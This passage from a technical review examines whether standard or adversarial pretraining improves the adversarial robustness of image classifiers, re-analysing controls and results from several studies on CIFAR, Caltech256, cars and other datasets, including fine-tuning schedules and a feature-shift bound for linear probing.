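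AutoAttack strengthens the case for pretraining. In the original papers, the early-stopped 34-20 network had higher robust accuracy than the pretrained one, 58% against 57.4%. In Croce and Hein's separate results for each part of AutoAttack, the pretrained network scored 57.23% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and the early-stopped one scored 57.00%. A targeted version, which pushes each image towards each of the nine wrong classes in turn, lowered these figures to 54.94% and 53.43%. Almost all of the pretrained network's lead under AutoAttack therefore comes from its greater resistance to targeted attacks.

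The source of the gain has also changed. In the 2019 study, it came from a lower boundary error, meaning that attacks overturned fewer of the pretrained network's correct answers. Under AutoAttack, the boundary error is 43.1% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, 32.2% for the pretrained network and 31.9% for the early-stopped one. The pretrained network's lead over the early-stopped one now comes from classifying 1.8 percentage points more of the unaltered images correctly.

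This weakens but does not refute the argument that robustness in particular required information that ImageNet supplied and CIFAR-10 lacked. Networks can trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, so adjusting the early-stopped network to reach 87.11% on clean images would probably reduce its robustness and increase pretraining's lead under attack.

Networks trained from scratch with later methods have surpassed the pretrained network's robust accuracy. One method, which also trains against small worst-case changes to the network's weights, gave a Wide ResNet 34-10 a robust accuracy of 56.17% in 2020. By 2022 the best network of that size trained without extra data had reached 58.04%. Pretraining is therefore unnecessary for reaching the 2019 level, but this is not a matched comparison, since the same methods might also have improved the fine-tuning of a pretrained network.

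### A less certain result on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, the pretrained network's robust accuracy falls from 33.5% in the 2019 paper to 28.42% under AutoAttack. The obvious control on RobustBench is an 18-layer ResNet from Rice and colleagues, which has a robust accuracy of 18.95%. Taken at face value, these results would give pretraining a 9.5-point lead, slightly more than the 9.2 points that Hendrycks and colleagues reported.

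That control is probably an overfitted checkpoint. Rice and colleagues reported 28.1% for their best CIFAR-100 checkpoint and 21.4% at the end of training. Croce and Hein measured 20.57% for the control under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the part of AutoAttack most like ordinary PGD. The same attack lowered the reported figure by only 0.5 points for the pretrained CIFAR-100 network and by one point for the early-stopped CIFAR-10 network. A drop of 0.8 points from 21.4% would be consistent with those results, but a drop of 7.5 points from 28.1% would be unusually large.

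The lead shrinks to 5.4 points if the comparison instead uses the best checkpoint's 28.1% accuracy under PGD. Part of this lead must come from architecture, because the 18-layer ResNet is much smaller than the pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, the best checkpoints of Rice and colleagues differed by 3.5 points between these two architectures. If the difference is similar on CIFAR-100, pretraining contributes about two points there, close to the estimate for CIFAR-10.

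A Wide ResNet 34-10 trained from scratch with the method that perturbs the weights reaches 28.86% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is within one standard error of the pretrained network's 28.42%.

### Self-supervised pretraining on the same images

Chen and colleagues trained a control network from scratch alongside their pretrained networks, which makes their study easier to interpret. But they pretrained on CIFAR-10's own images, so their gain of 3.83 points is evidence for the benefit of an extra training task, not of an extra dataset.

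Besides the rotation task, Chen and colleagues used a jigsaw task and one called Selfie, in which the network chooses the right piece to fill a gap in an image. During adversarial pretraining, an attacker alters the images to make the network fail at the task. After pretraining, they copied the first three blocks of the network into a 50-layer ResNet, gave the remaining layers random weights and adversarially trained the whole network to classify CIFAR-10 images.

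Training from scratch gave a robust accuracy of 47.22% under 20-step PGD. The table shows the results after pretraining, with the gain over training from scratch in brackets.

| Task | Adversarial pretraining | Standard pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie | 51.05% (+3.83) | 50.42% (+3.20) |
| Rotation | 50.40% (+3.18) | 50.95% (+3.73) |
| Jigsaw | 49.61% (+2.39) | 50.94% (+3.72) |

The gains are at least three times the standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to the choice of test images. But the control may again be the problem, because Chen and colleagues chose each network's checkpoint for these results by its clean accuracy. In adversarial training, clean accuracy can keep rising while robust accuracy falls, so this rule tends to select an overfitted checkpoint.

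The epochs they list fit this explanation. The learning rate fell by a factor of ten at epoch 30 and again at epoch 50. The control's checkpoint came from epoch 99, long after both drops, and the adversarially pretrained networks' checkpoints came from epochs 46 to 50. Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network lost 8.2 points between its best checkpoint and the end of training, so a loss just under half that size in the control would account for the 3.83 points.

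In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues also pretrained on 30,000, 50,000 or 150,000 new images from the Tiny Images collection, chosen to match CIFAR-10's ten classes, and then adversarially fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 49.64%, 49.66% and 50.61%, respectively, or 2.4 to 3.4 points above training from scratch.

These gains are no larger than those from pretraining on CIFAR-10 itself. Pretraining on 50,000 new images worked about as well as the weakest of the three tasks did on the original images. Using five times as many new images added 0.97 points, less than 1.5 standard errors. This is also a mild test of pretraining on a different dataset, since the new images and CIFAR-10's came from the same collection. In this experiment, most of the benefit seems to come from the pretraining stage, or from the comparison with an overfitted control, and little from the new images.

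The highest robust accuracy in the study, 54.64%, comes from averaging the predictions of three fine-tuned networks. Chen and colleagues combined them because attacks that fooled one often failed on another. The ensemble's robust accuracy on RobustBench is 51.56% under AutoAttack, lower than that of the single early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues. Comparing the ensemble with one 50-layer ResNet trained from scratch is also unfair, because averaging three networks can improve robustness without any pretraining.

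### Recent experiments

Controls remain rare in recent work. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* presents fine-tuning as a more efficient alternative to training from scratch, which is a claim about efficiency, not robustness. John and Behmanush compared three ImageNet-pretrained architectures only with each other, and their attacks may also have been too weak. They tested perturbation sizes of up to 0.5, and the accuracy of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 never fell below 23.2% under PGD. If pixel values were on a scale from 0 to 1, no network could exceed 10% accuracy at 0.5, so the attack missed many perturbations that would have worked.

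Wünsch's (2026) bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks*, does include a control. Wünsch adversarially trained a Wide ResNet 34-10 on CIFAR-10 and adapted it to CIFAR-100. In the relevant experiment, Wünsch reset the last one to five blocks to random weights, kept the earlier blocks fixed and adversarially trained the reset blocks for 30 epochs. The control was a network trained adversarially on CIFAR-100 from scratch for 200 epochs.

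The thesis measures robustness differently from the other studies. For each test image that a network classifies correctly, Wünsch searched for the smallest perturbation limit at which a 40-step PGD attack succeeds. The network's score is the median of these limits.

| Network on CIFAR-100 | Clean accuracy | Median limit that fools it |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, 200 epochs | 52.8% | 0.018 |
| Pretrained, last block reset | 45.3% | 0.022 |
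| Pretrained, last two blocks reset | 47.8% | 0.022 |
| Pretrained, all five blocks reset | 41.6% | 0.022 |

On the scale from 0 to 255, the medians are about 4.6 steps for the control and 5.6 for the adapted networks. Wünsch concluded that adversarial retraining gives comparable robustness and accuracy in a tenth of the time. The retraining runs took about 14 hours on average, compared with 135 for the control, but training the source network took another 152 hours.

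The last row undermines any claim that the extra robustness came from CIFAR-10. Resetting all five blocks erases practically everything the network learned from that dataset, and Wünsch calls this equivalent to training from scratch, yet the median stayed at 0.022. A more likely cause is training time, because the control trained for 200 epochs without early stopping and the others for 30, which gave the control far more opportunity to overfit.

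The measure may also favour the adapted networks. A less accurate network gets mainly the easy images right, and these may take larger changes to misclassify. In an extreme case from the thesis, a network with a clean accuracy of only 10.5% had a median of 0.028, higher than any in the table.

The result is less favourable when all test images are counted. At a limit of 0.018, the control still correctly classifies half of the 52.8% of images it got right without an attack, or about 26% of all images. At 0.022, the best adapted network still correctly classifies half of its 47.8%, or about 24%. Because the two limits differ, these figures do not show which network would have the higher robust accuracy at 8/255 or any other common limit. The thesis is a student project with one such experiment on photographs, so it adds little evidence either way about the size of the gain.

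### The controlled comparisons side by side

In every comparison in the table, both networks had plain adversarial training on the target dataset. Gains are in percentage points of robust accuracy unless otherwise noted. Only ImageNet is clearly a different kind of source from its target, and every ImageNet row depends on one of two pretrained networks, one for CIFAR-10 and the other for CIFAR-100.

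| Pretrained network | Control | Source | Target | Attack | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Wide ResNet 28-10 | Their published control, possibly a different wide ResNet | ImageNet, 32×32 | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | +11.6 |
| Same | Mądry and colleagues, 34-10 | ImageNet, 32×32 | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +10.9 |
| Same | Rice and colleagues, 28-10, best checkpoint | ImageNet, 32×32 | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | −0.3 |
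| Same | Rice and colleagues, 34-20, early-stopped | ImageNet, 32×32 | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | +1.5 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, Wide ResNet 28-10 | Their published control | ImageNet, 32×32 | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 20 steps | +9.2 |
| Same | Rice and colleagues, 18-layer ResNet, best checkpoint | ImageNet, 32×32 | CIFAR-100 | PGD | +5.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, 50-layer ResNet, adversarial pretraining | Same architecture, probably overfitted | CIFAR-10 itself | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | +2.4 to +3.8 |
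| Chen and colleagues, 50-layer ResNet, standard pretraining | Same | CIFAR-10 itself | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | +3.2 to +3.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, 50-layer ResNet, adversarial pretraining | Same | Tiny Images | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | +2.4 to +3.4 |
| Wünsch, Wide ResNet 34-10 | Same architecture, 200 epochs | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PGD, 40 steps | Median limit 0.004 higher, clean accuracy at least 5 points lower |

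## Does the pretraining itself have to be adversarial?

A network can become robust without adversarial pretraining, but adversarial pretraining often makes it more robust. In one set of experiments on photographs of cars, a convolutional network with adversarial pretraining on ImageNet had a robust accuracy of 68.4%. Networks of the same basic design without adversarial pretraining reached 57.7% after pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet and 74.1% after pretraining on about two billion captioned images. The value of adversarial pretraining depends on the network, the source data, the perturbation limit and the fine-tuning method. All the networks in this section had adversarial fine-tuning unless otherwise noted.

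### Adversarial training in one phase or both

Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed non-adversarial pretraining in a single remark, but Zhang, Sang and colleagues later published figures for an 18-layer ResNet. They compared adversarial training on ImageNet only, on the target dataset only, and on both. They tested the models with ten-step PGD, again with a perturbation limit of only 0.5/255. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

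| Target dataset | No adversarial training | Pretraining only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.34 | 66.10 | 74.53 | 86.93 |
| Food | 22.30 | 44.50 | 52.77 | 58.48 |
| Cars | 18.57 | 45.49 | 44.04 | 59.02 |
| Flowers | 27.86 | 77.98 | 71.93 | 77.28 |
| NICO (includes many animals) | 28.33 | 83.93 | 80.89 | 76.68 |
| Pets | 15.70 | 75.44 | 31.56 | 64.49 |

The last two columns both use adversarial fine-tuning and differ only in the kind of pretraining. Adversarial pretraining added 12.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 15.0 on cars and 32.9 on pets. It added five or six points on food and flowers, but lowered the result on NICO by 4.2 points.

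On CIFAR-10, adversarial fine-tuning improved robust accuracy more than adversarial pretraining did, and using both was best. On pets, adversarial pretraining with standard fine-tuning gave the highest robust accuracy, and adding adversarial fine-tuning lowered it by 11 points. The reversal is explained by clean accuracy, which was 86.0% with adversarial pretraining only and 71.5% with both. An attacker limited to half a colour step can turn few correct answers into wrong ones, so a network with lower clean accuracy usually has lower robust accuracy too. The boundary error on pets was smaller with both, at 7.0 points against 10.6, and adversarial training in both phases gave the smallest boundary error on every dataset in the table.

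The network trained adversarially only during fine-tuning did much worse on pets than an ordinary network trained from scratch. Its clean accuracy was 40.3%, compared with 60.6%, and its robustness was 31.6%, compared with 40.2%. Something about combining a standard backbone with an adversarial objective kept it from learning the task.

Zhang, Sang and colleagues did not adversarially train any network from scratch, so their results show which of the two kinds of pretraining works better, but not whether either is better than no pretraining.

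### The case that it is necessary

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *TWINS*, called adversarial pretraining "indispensable to downstream robustness" after a ResNet-50 reached 48.37% on Caltech256 with adversarial pretraining, 39.86% with standard pretraining and 31.78% from scratch. Adversarial pretraining had a clear advantage, but standard pretraining also helped, beating training from scratch by eight points.

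Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* that adversarial pretraining is necessary, based on a larger experiment. They used two transformers, ViT and Swin, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another, so the results may not carry over to convolutional networks. They compared standard and adversarial pretraining on ImageNet and fine-tuned with six methods that differ in how many weights they train. One of these, LoRA, keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains small matrices whose output is added to that of the pretrained weights. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under ten-step PGD at 8/255 for three of the six methods.

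| Network | Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Caltech256, standard | Caltech256, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Whole network | 50.45 | 51.62 | 25.91 | 36.68 |
| Swin | Whole network | 51.79 | 59.12 | 34.77 | 49.13 |
| ViT | LoRA | 47.68 | 56.28 | 1.07 | 45.16 |
| Swin | LoRA | 47.67 | 56.88 | 0.28 | 50.25 |
| ViT | Last layer only | 0.21 | 35.81 | 0.50 | 48.22 |
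| Swin | Last layer only | 1.62 | 37.30 | 0.60 | 54.47 |

Pretraining does have to be adversarial for linear probing, because the backbone stays fixed and keeps all its weaknesses. LoRA can alter the features somewhat. With a standard backbone, it worked on CIFAR-10 but failed completely on Caltech256.

When Hua and colleagues trained every weight, the advantage of adversarial pretraining varied widely. It was 14.4 points for Swin on Caltech256 but only 1.2 points for ViT on CIFAR-10, which is less than two standard errors. Dataset size may explain the difference, because CIFAR-10 has more than three times as many training images as their version of Caltech256 and so gave a standard backbone more chances to replace its fragile features, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

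### Forty backbones compared

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a much broader set of 40 backbones, five of them adversarially pretrained. It combines each backbone with two losses, the plain adversarial training loss and TRADES. Each of the 80 combinations was adversarially fine-tuned in three ways, all with a perturbation limit of 4/255: the whole network for 50 epochs, the whole network for five, and only the last layer for 50. The six target datasets are small, with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images.

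The tests covered clean images, images with common defects such as blur or snow, and AutoAttack under three different measures of distance. Six datasets and five conditions make 30 contests, and the main ranking adds up how well each combination $i$ placed in them:

$$B(i)=\sum_{v=1}^{30}\bigl(m_v-\mathrm{rank}_v(i)\bigr).$$

Here $\mathrm{rank}_v(i)$ is the combination's place in contest $v$ and $m_v$ is the last place in that contest, which is 80 if there are no ties. The highest possible score is 2,370.

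Among combinations that fine-tuned the whole network for 50 epochs, a ConvNeXt-B with standard pretraining on ImageNet-22k and TRADES fine-tuning ranked first. ConvNeXt is a convolutional design that borrows several features from transformers, and B is its "base" size, with 80 to 90 million weights. ImageNet-22k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. The winning combination scored 2,281, equivalent to about fourth place in an average contest, and its accuracy averaged 66% over the 30 contests. The best combination with an adversarially pretrained backbone came ninth.

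With less training, the order changed, and adversarially pretrained backbones took the first four places after five epochs and the first eight in linear probing. Each batch held 1,042 images, so five epochs allowed only about 35 updates to the weights on the largest target dataset and about five on the smallest. In so few updates, a standard backbone cannot catch up with one that already resists attacks.

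But the rankings exaggerate that head start. In linear probing, a small network with standard pretraining and an average accuracy of 3% came ninth, ahead of a Swin transformer with 27%. This is probably because a network that gives nearly every image the same answer keeps its few correct answers under attack, while an attack can reduce the accuracy of a good but fragile classifier to zero. By average accuracy, the best adversarially pretrained backbone still led in both short protocols, but only by 26% to 24% after five epochs and 30% to 27% in linear probing.

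The overall winner also had more source data than any adversarially pretrained backbone, since all five of those had trained on ImageNet-1k, the usual ImageNet with 1,000 classes. A fairer test compares networks with the same architecture, source data and loss, which the benchmark allows for three convolutional networks. One of them, ConvNeXt-T, is the "tiny" version of ConvNeXt and has about as many weights as a ResNet-50. The ranks below are out of 80, after training the whole network for 50 epochs.

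| Network | Fine-tuning loss | Rank, standard pretraining | Rank, adversarial pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | TRADES | 10 | 9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Plain adversarial | 17 | 18 |
| ConvNeXt-T | TRADES | 15 | 26 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Plain adversarial | 28 | 40 |
| ResNet-50 | TRADES | 65 | 45 |
| ResNet-50 | Plain adversarial | 64 | 36 |

Adversarial pretraining clearly helped the ResNet-50, made no real difference to ConvNeXt-B and seems to have hurt ConvNeXt-T. The benchmark also allows matched comparisons for two transformers. Under both losses, one did better with adversarial pretraining and the other with standard pretraining. Across all ten matched pairs, each kind of pretraining did better in five.

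These ranks cover more than robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Two of the five conditions involve no attacker, and standard pretraining tends to do well on them, so adversarial pretraining could be somewhat better against attacks than the table suggests. The benchmark also has no networks trained from scratch, so it can't show how much either kind of pretraining helped compared with no pretraining.

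### Why adversarial fine-tuning can stall

Ngnawé and colleagues studied why standard backbones sometimes fail as badly as the one that Zhang, Sang and colleagues fine-tuned on pets. They fine-tuned two transformers on five datasets for 50 epochs, at limits from 0 to 9/255. With standard fine-tuning, accuracy on held-out clean images rose from the first epoch. With a limit of 4/255, it stayed below 5% until about epoch 10 on Caltech256, about epoch 25 on cars and past epoch 30 on aircraft.

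This delay grew with the perturbation limit, and longer delays went with lower final accuracy (correlation above 0.9). A network that learns nothing useful for 30 of its 50 epochs has only 20 left to learn the task.

Ngnawé and colleagues traced the delay to a conflict near a standard backbone's weights, where changes that reduce the loss on clean images increase the loss on attacked ones. This conflict is to be expected if the backbone's most useful features for the new task are the non-robust ones it learned in pretraining, because an adversarial objective penalizes the network for using them before it has learned replacements.

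Their remedy is to let the network learn the task first and introduce the attack gradually. At epoch $t$, the training limit is $\varepsilon(t)=\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g$, where $\varepsilon_g$ is the final limit and

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2.\end{cases}$$

With $T_1=12$ and $T_2=37$, the network trains on unaltered images for the first 12 epochs. The final limit is 4/255, so at epoch 20, when $\alpha$ is 8/25, or 0.32, the attacker may change each colour value by up to about 1.3/255. The limit rises to about 2.9/255 at epoch 30 and stays at 4/255 from epoch 37.

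They chose the two numbers from the worst case, a Swin transformer on aircraft. With standard fine-tuning, it needed 11 epochs to reach 90% of its final accuracy, and with a fixed limit the average delay was about 37 epochs. They then varied the schedule for the same network on the cars dataset, which has 196 classes.

| Training limit over 50 epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
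| Full limit throughout | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Rises from epoch 0 to 30 | 78.4% | 44.7% |
| Rises from epoch 5 to 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Rises from epoch 12 to 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Jumps to the full limit at epoch 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Jumps to the full limit at epoch 25 | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Raising the attack strength gradually matters more than giving the network a head start. A network that had learned the task for 12 or 25 epochs lost everything it had learned when the attack was introduced at full strength, and it never recovered. These results are also better evidence that the delay does harm than the correlation is, because Ngnawé and colleagues changed the schedule and the outcome changed with it.

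Across six standard backbones and five datasets, the schedule always raised clean accuracy. At 8/255 it also raised robust accuracy in 28 of the 30 cases. At 4/255 the fixed limit gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30, so raising the limit gradually may somewhat reduce robustness when a backbone can already adapt.

### Scheduling against adversarial pretraining

Ngnawé and colleagues also fine-tuned adversarially pretrained backbones on three of the datasets, so their results show how much of the gap the schedule closes. The table below gives the convolutional networks' robust accuracy in percent at 4/255. CLIP is a form of standard pretraining in which a network learns to match images with their captions.

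| Network and pretraining | Training limit | Cars | Aircraft | Caltech256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard, ImageNet-1k | Fixed | 2.9 | 2.9 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-50, standard, ImageNet-1k | Scheduled | 19.3 | 11.1 | 34.7 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial, ImageNet-1k | Fixed | 45.8 | 41.8 | 48.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B, standard, ImageNet-22k then 1k | Fixed | 43.2 | 4.5 | 61.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B, standard, ImageNet-22k then 1k | Scheduled | 57.7 | 38.0 | 61.5 |
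| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP, two billion captioned images | Fixed | 1.6 | 2.5 | 42.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B, CLIP, two billion captioned images | Scheduled | 74.1 | 50.7 | 52.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarial, ImageNet-1k | Fixed | 68.4 | 62.0 | 67.1 |

The ResNet-50 rows give the best-controlled comparison, because both backbones were pretrained on the same source data. On cars, the schedule raised the standard network's clean accuracy from 4.2% to 70.0%, so the network did learn the task. But its robust accuracy rose only to 19.3%, 26.5 points below that of the adversarially pretrained network, so an attacker could still make most of the new correct answers wrong.

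For ConvNeXt-B, the schedule brought the standard ImageNet backbone closer to the adversarially pretrained one, reducing the gap on cars from 25.2 points with a fixed limit to 10.7. The standard backbone was pretrained on a larger dataset, so the gap might be wider with equal source data.

The scheduled CLIP network beat the adversarially pretrained one on cars by 5.7 points. With 1,000 test images, the standard error of the difference is about two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This one result refutes the claim that robust pretraining is indispensable, if that means nothing else can do as well. It is weak evidence about how adversarial pretraining would compare on equal terms, since the CLIP backbone was trained on more than a thousand times as many different images. CLIP's advantage also did not extend to aircraft and Caltech256, where the adversarially pretrained network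 led by 11.3 and 14.4 points, and by 13.5 and 12.7 at 8/255. Captions on the web often give a car's make and model, which may be why CLIP did so well on cars, but nobody has tested this.

Adversarially pretrained backbones gained much less from the schedule. On cars, the schedule raised the ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy from 86.1% to 88.4% but lowered its robust accuracy from 68.4% to 63.9%. The backbone's features already withstood attacks, so the schedule had less conflict to resolve.

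Ngnawé and colleagues prefer a measure they call expected robustness, the average accuracy over all perturbation limits from zero to the target:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g}\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)\,d\varepsilon .$$

$\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)$ is the accuracy of network $f$ at limit $\varepsilon$. The measure includes clean accuracy and accuracy under weaker attacks, so scheduled networks compare better on it. For the ResNet-50 on cars, it narrows the gap to 16.2 points (43.4% against 59.6%). It is suitable when attacks vary in strength. An attacker who can use the whole limit will do so, and in that case ordinary robust accuracy is the relevant figure.

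All of these results come from a ten-step version of Auto-PGD. The team ran the full AutoAttack only on the Swin transformer, where it lowered the scheduled network's robust accuracy on cars from 43.2% to 42.0%. A similar drop for the convolutional networks would leave most of the comparisons unchanged.

### Larger source datasets

Standard pretraining on enough images would be an attractive replacement for adversarial pretraining, if it worked, because it takes less computation per image. Hua and colleagues used transformers that had been pretrained against a three-step attack, which takes four passes over each batch instead of one. With the same computation, standard pretraining could run for the same number of epochs on about four times as many images.

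Hua and colleagues tested the idea with a CLIP-pretrained ViT, which did worse than the one with standard pretraining on ImageNet-1k. After full fine-tuning at 8/255, the CLIP model's robust accuracy was 45.26% on CIFAR-10 and 5.29% on Caltech256, compared with 50.45% and 25.91% for the ImageNet model. They concluded that a smaller robust backbone is a better choice than a larger non-robust one.

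*A Guide to Robust Generalization* includes several backbones that differ mainly in their pretraining data. The table gives their average accuracy, in percent, over the paper's 30 contests after 50 epochs of fine-tuning with TRADES.

| Source for standard pretraining | ConvNeXt-B | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 54.7 | 52.0 | 41.7 |
| ImageNet-22k | 66.0 | 50.2 | 30.7 |
| ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet-1k | 56.7 | 55.0 | 25.9 |
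| Two billion captioned images (CLIP) | 64.7 | – | 42.8 |

Pretraining ConvNeXt-B on the larger sources added about ten points or more, unless training on ImageNet-1k followed. Adversarial pretraining on ImageNet-1k gave the same network 55.4%, hardly more than standard pretraining on the same images, so for this architecture more data helped far more than adversarial pretraining. This was not true of the other two networks, where ImageNet-22k did slightly worse than ImageNet-1k for ConvNeXt-T and much worse for ViT-B. The backbones come from different teams with different training recipes, and the caption-based source changes the task as well as the amount of data, so none of these columns isolates the effect of dataset size.

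Using standard fine-tuning, Zhang, Sang and colleagues showed that the content of the source dataset matters even when its size is fixed. They pretrained on 50,000 images in ten classes, either from CIFAR-10 or from the animals in ImageNet, and fine-tuned on pets. The ImageNet animals gave higher clean accuracy (75.9% against 62.9%) but lower robust accuracy (17.0% against 26.5%). The network learned more useful features from the richer images, but also more fragile ones. Adversarial fine-tuning can remove some of the fragile features, which may be why a richer source can help in the benchmark.

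### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the perturbation limit. Hua and colleagues used 8/255 and the benchmark used 4/255. A backbone with standard pretraining can work at 4/255 and fail at 8/255, so testing only at the higher limit can make it look useless for a task. In the experiments of Ngnawé and colleagues, the ConvNeXt-B with standard ImageNet pretraining and a fixed limit had a clean accuracy of 69.6% and a robust accuracy of 43.2% on cars at 4/255. At 8/255, these fell to 5.3% and 2.6%.

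The choice of loss matters too. Hua and colleagues used plain adversarial training and found CLIP pretraining worse than ImageNet-1k for a ViT. In the benchmark, the same loss also gave CLIP a lower average accuracy (28.5%) than ImageNet-1k (37.7%). With TRADES, CLIP was slightly ahead. TRADES includes the ordinary loss on clean images, and the benchmark gave the other term a low weight ($\beta=1$), so the network gets a direct signal about the new classes from the first update. This may provide some of the same benefit as a schedule.

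The CLIP ConvNeXt-B gives further reason to think so, because the benchmark and Ngnawé and colleagues used the same public weights, the same limit of 4/255 and 50 epochs. With plain adversarial training at a fixed limit, Ngnawé and colleagues got clean accuracy of about 3% on both cars and aircraft. In the benchmark, TRADES at a fixed limit averaged 64.7% over all six datasets. If the network had failed as badly on cars and aircraft there, it would have needed to average about 95% on the other four, attacks included, which is not believable. The network must therefore have learned at least one of the two tasks without any schedule.

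Tuning could also explain some of that difference. The benchmark spent up to 140 minutes tuning each combination and allowed different learning rates for the backbone and the new layer. Ngnawé and colleagues searched for 30 minutes, chose the settings that gave the best clean accuracy with a fixed limit, and reused them for the schedule. Their published schedule was also not the most robust one. On cars, the Swin transformer gained another 5.4 points when the limit rose between epochs 5 and 25. Better tuning might therefore close more of the gap to adversarial pretraining, although the gap is very large for the ResNet-50.

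The evidence for adversarial pretraining is most consistent for that network, where the advantage appears at both 4/255 and 8/255, with and without TRADES, and with the source dataset held constant. For ConvNeXt, the two studies' results differ. Adversarial pretraining leads standard ImageNet pretraining by at least ten points on cars and aircraft in the first study, but has no lead in the benchmark's matched pairs. The first study used plain adversarial training and measured only $\ell_\infty$ robustness, which favours adversarial pretraining. The benchmark used TRADES, longer tuning and a ranking that includes clean images, all of which favour standard pretraining. Fine-tuning both ConvNeXt backbones from ImageNet-1k with TRADES and a schedule, and reporting $\ell_\infty$ accuracy separately, would show which of these differences matters.

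## How much robustness survives fine-tuning?

Standard fine-tuning of all of a network's layers usually removes almost all the robustness gained from adversarial pretraining, at least at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Freezing the backbone preserves part of it. In one experiment, a network adversarially pretrained on CIFAR-100 had a robust accuracy of 17.7% on CIFAR-10 when fine-tuning changed only its last layer, and 0.6% when the other layers could change almost freely. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from scratch gave 45.8%. Adversarial fine-tuning gives much higher robust accuracy than standard fine-tuning, but on a target dataset as large as CIFAR-10, most of that robustness does not depend on pretraining.

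### Why fixed features can keep a classifier robust

In linear probing, the backbone turns an image $x$ into a list of features, $g(x)$. The new last layer then computes the score of each class $k$ as a weighted sum of the features, $W_k\cdot g(x)$. The correct class $y$ therefore leads another class $j$ by

$$m_j=(W_y-W_j)\cdot g(x).$$

A perturbation $\delta$ can affect this lead only by moving the features. If it moves them by $\Delta=g(x+\delta)-g(x)$, the lead changes by $(W_y-W_j)\cdot\Delta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that change is at most $\|W_y-W_j\|_2\,\|\Delta\|_2$, the product of the two lengths. The prediction therefore cannot change if every permitted perturbation satisfies

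$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{m_j}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}.$$

Suppose the correct class scores 3 higher than the next-highest class, and the difference between their weight vectors has length 2. The prediction is safe if the features move by less than 1.5. With 640 features, a perturbation that changes each one by 0.05 moves them by 0.05 × √640, or about 1.3, so the prediction is safe. If each feature changes by 0.1, the distance is about 2.5 and the lead could fall by as much as 5.1, so the bound no longer guarantees the prediction. The classifier may still be robust, because the lead falls by 5.1 only if the features move in exactly the most damaging direction. A shift of the same length in a random direction would typically change the lead by only about 0.2.

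*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves this condition and a related bound on the loss. Let $s$ be the largest distance an attacker can move an image's features, averaged over the images, and let $w$ be the length of the longest class weight vector. An attack can raise the average cross-entropy loss by at most $2ws$. Since $s$ doesn't depend on labels, it can be measured on target images before any training on them.

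The bound on the loss was too loose to be useful in the experiments. For a backbone adversarially pretrained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, $w$ was 4.4 and $s$ was 0.98. With these values, the bound allows the loss to rise by 8.6, but the measured rise was 0.74. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the bound cannot rule out a network that does far worse than guessing. For an ImageNet backbone on the same target, the bound was about 60 and the measured rise was 4.1.

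The condition for individual images gives more information. The table shows results for linear probing on unaltered target images.

| Source and perturbation limit | Target | Average feature shift, $s$ | Robust accuracy | Images that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Clothing | 2.11 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Buildings and landscapes | 1.05 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
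| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Clothing | 53.2 | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Buildings and landscapes | 2.75 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition withstood the attack, as did many that didn't. Meeting the condition doesn't quite prove robustness, because Nern and colleagues only estimated the feature shifts, using PGD.

The results also show that feature stability depends on the images as well as the backbone. The ImageNet backbone's features moved by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet, but by 12 times as much on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to ImageNet size. A network can therefore be robust on its source dataset but fragile on the target dataset before fine-tuning changes any of the backbone's weights.

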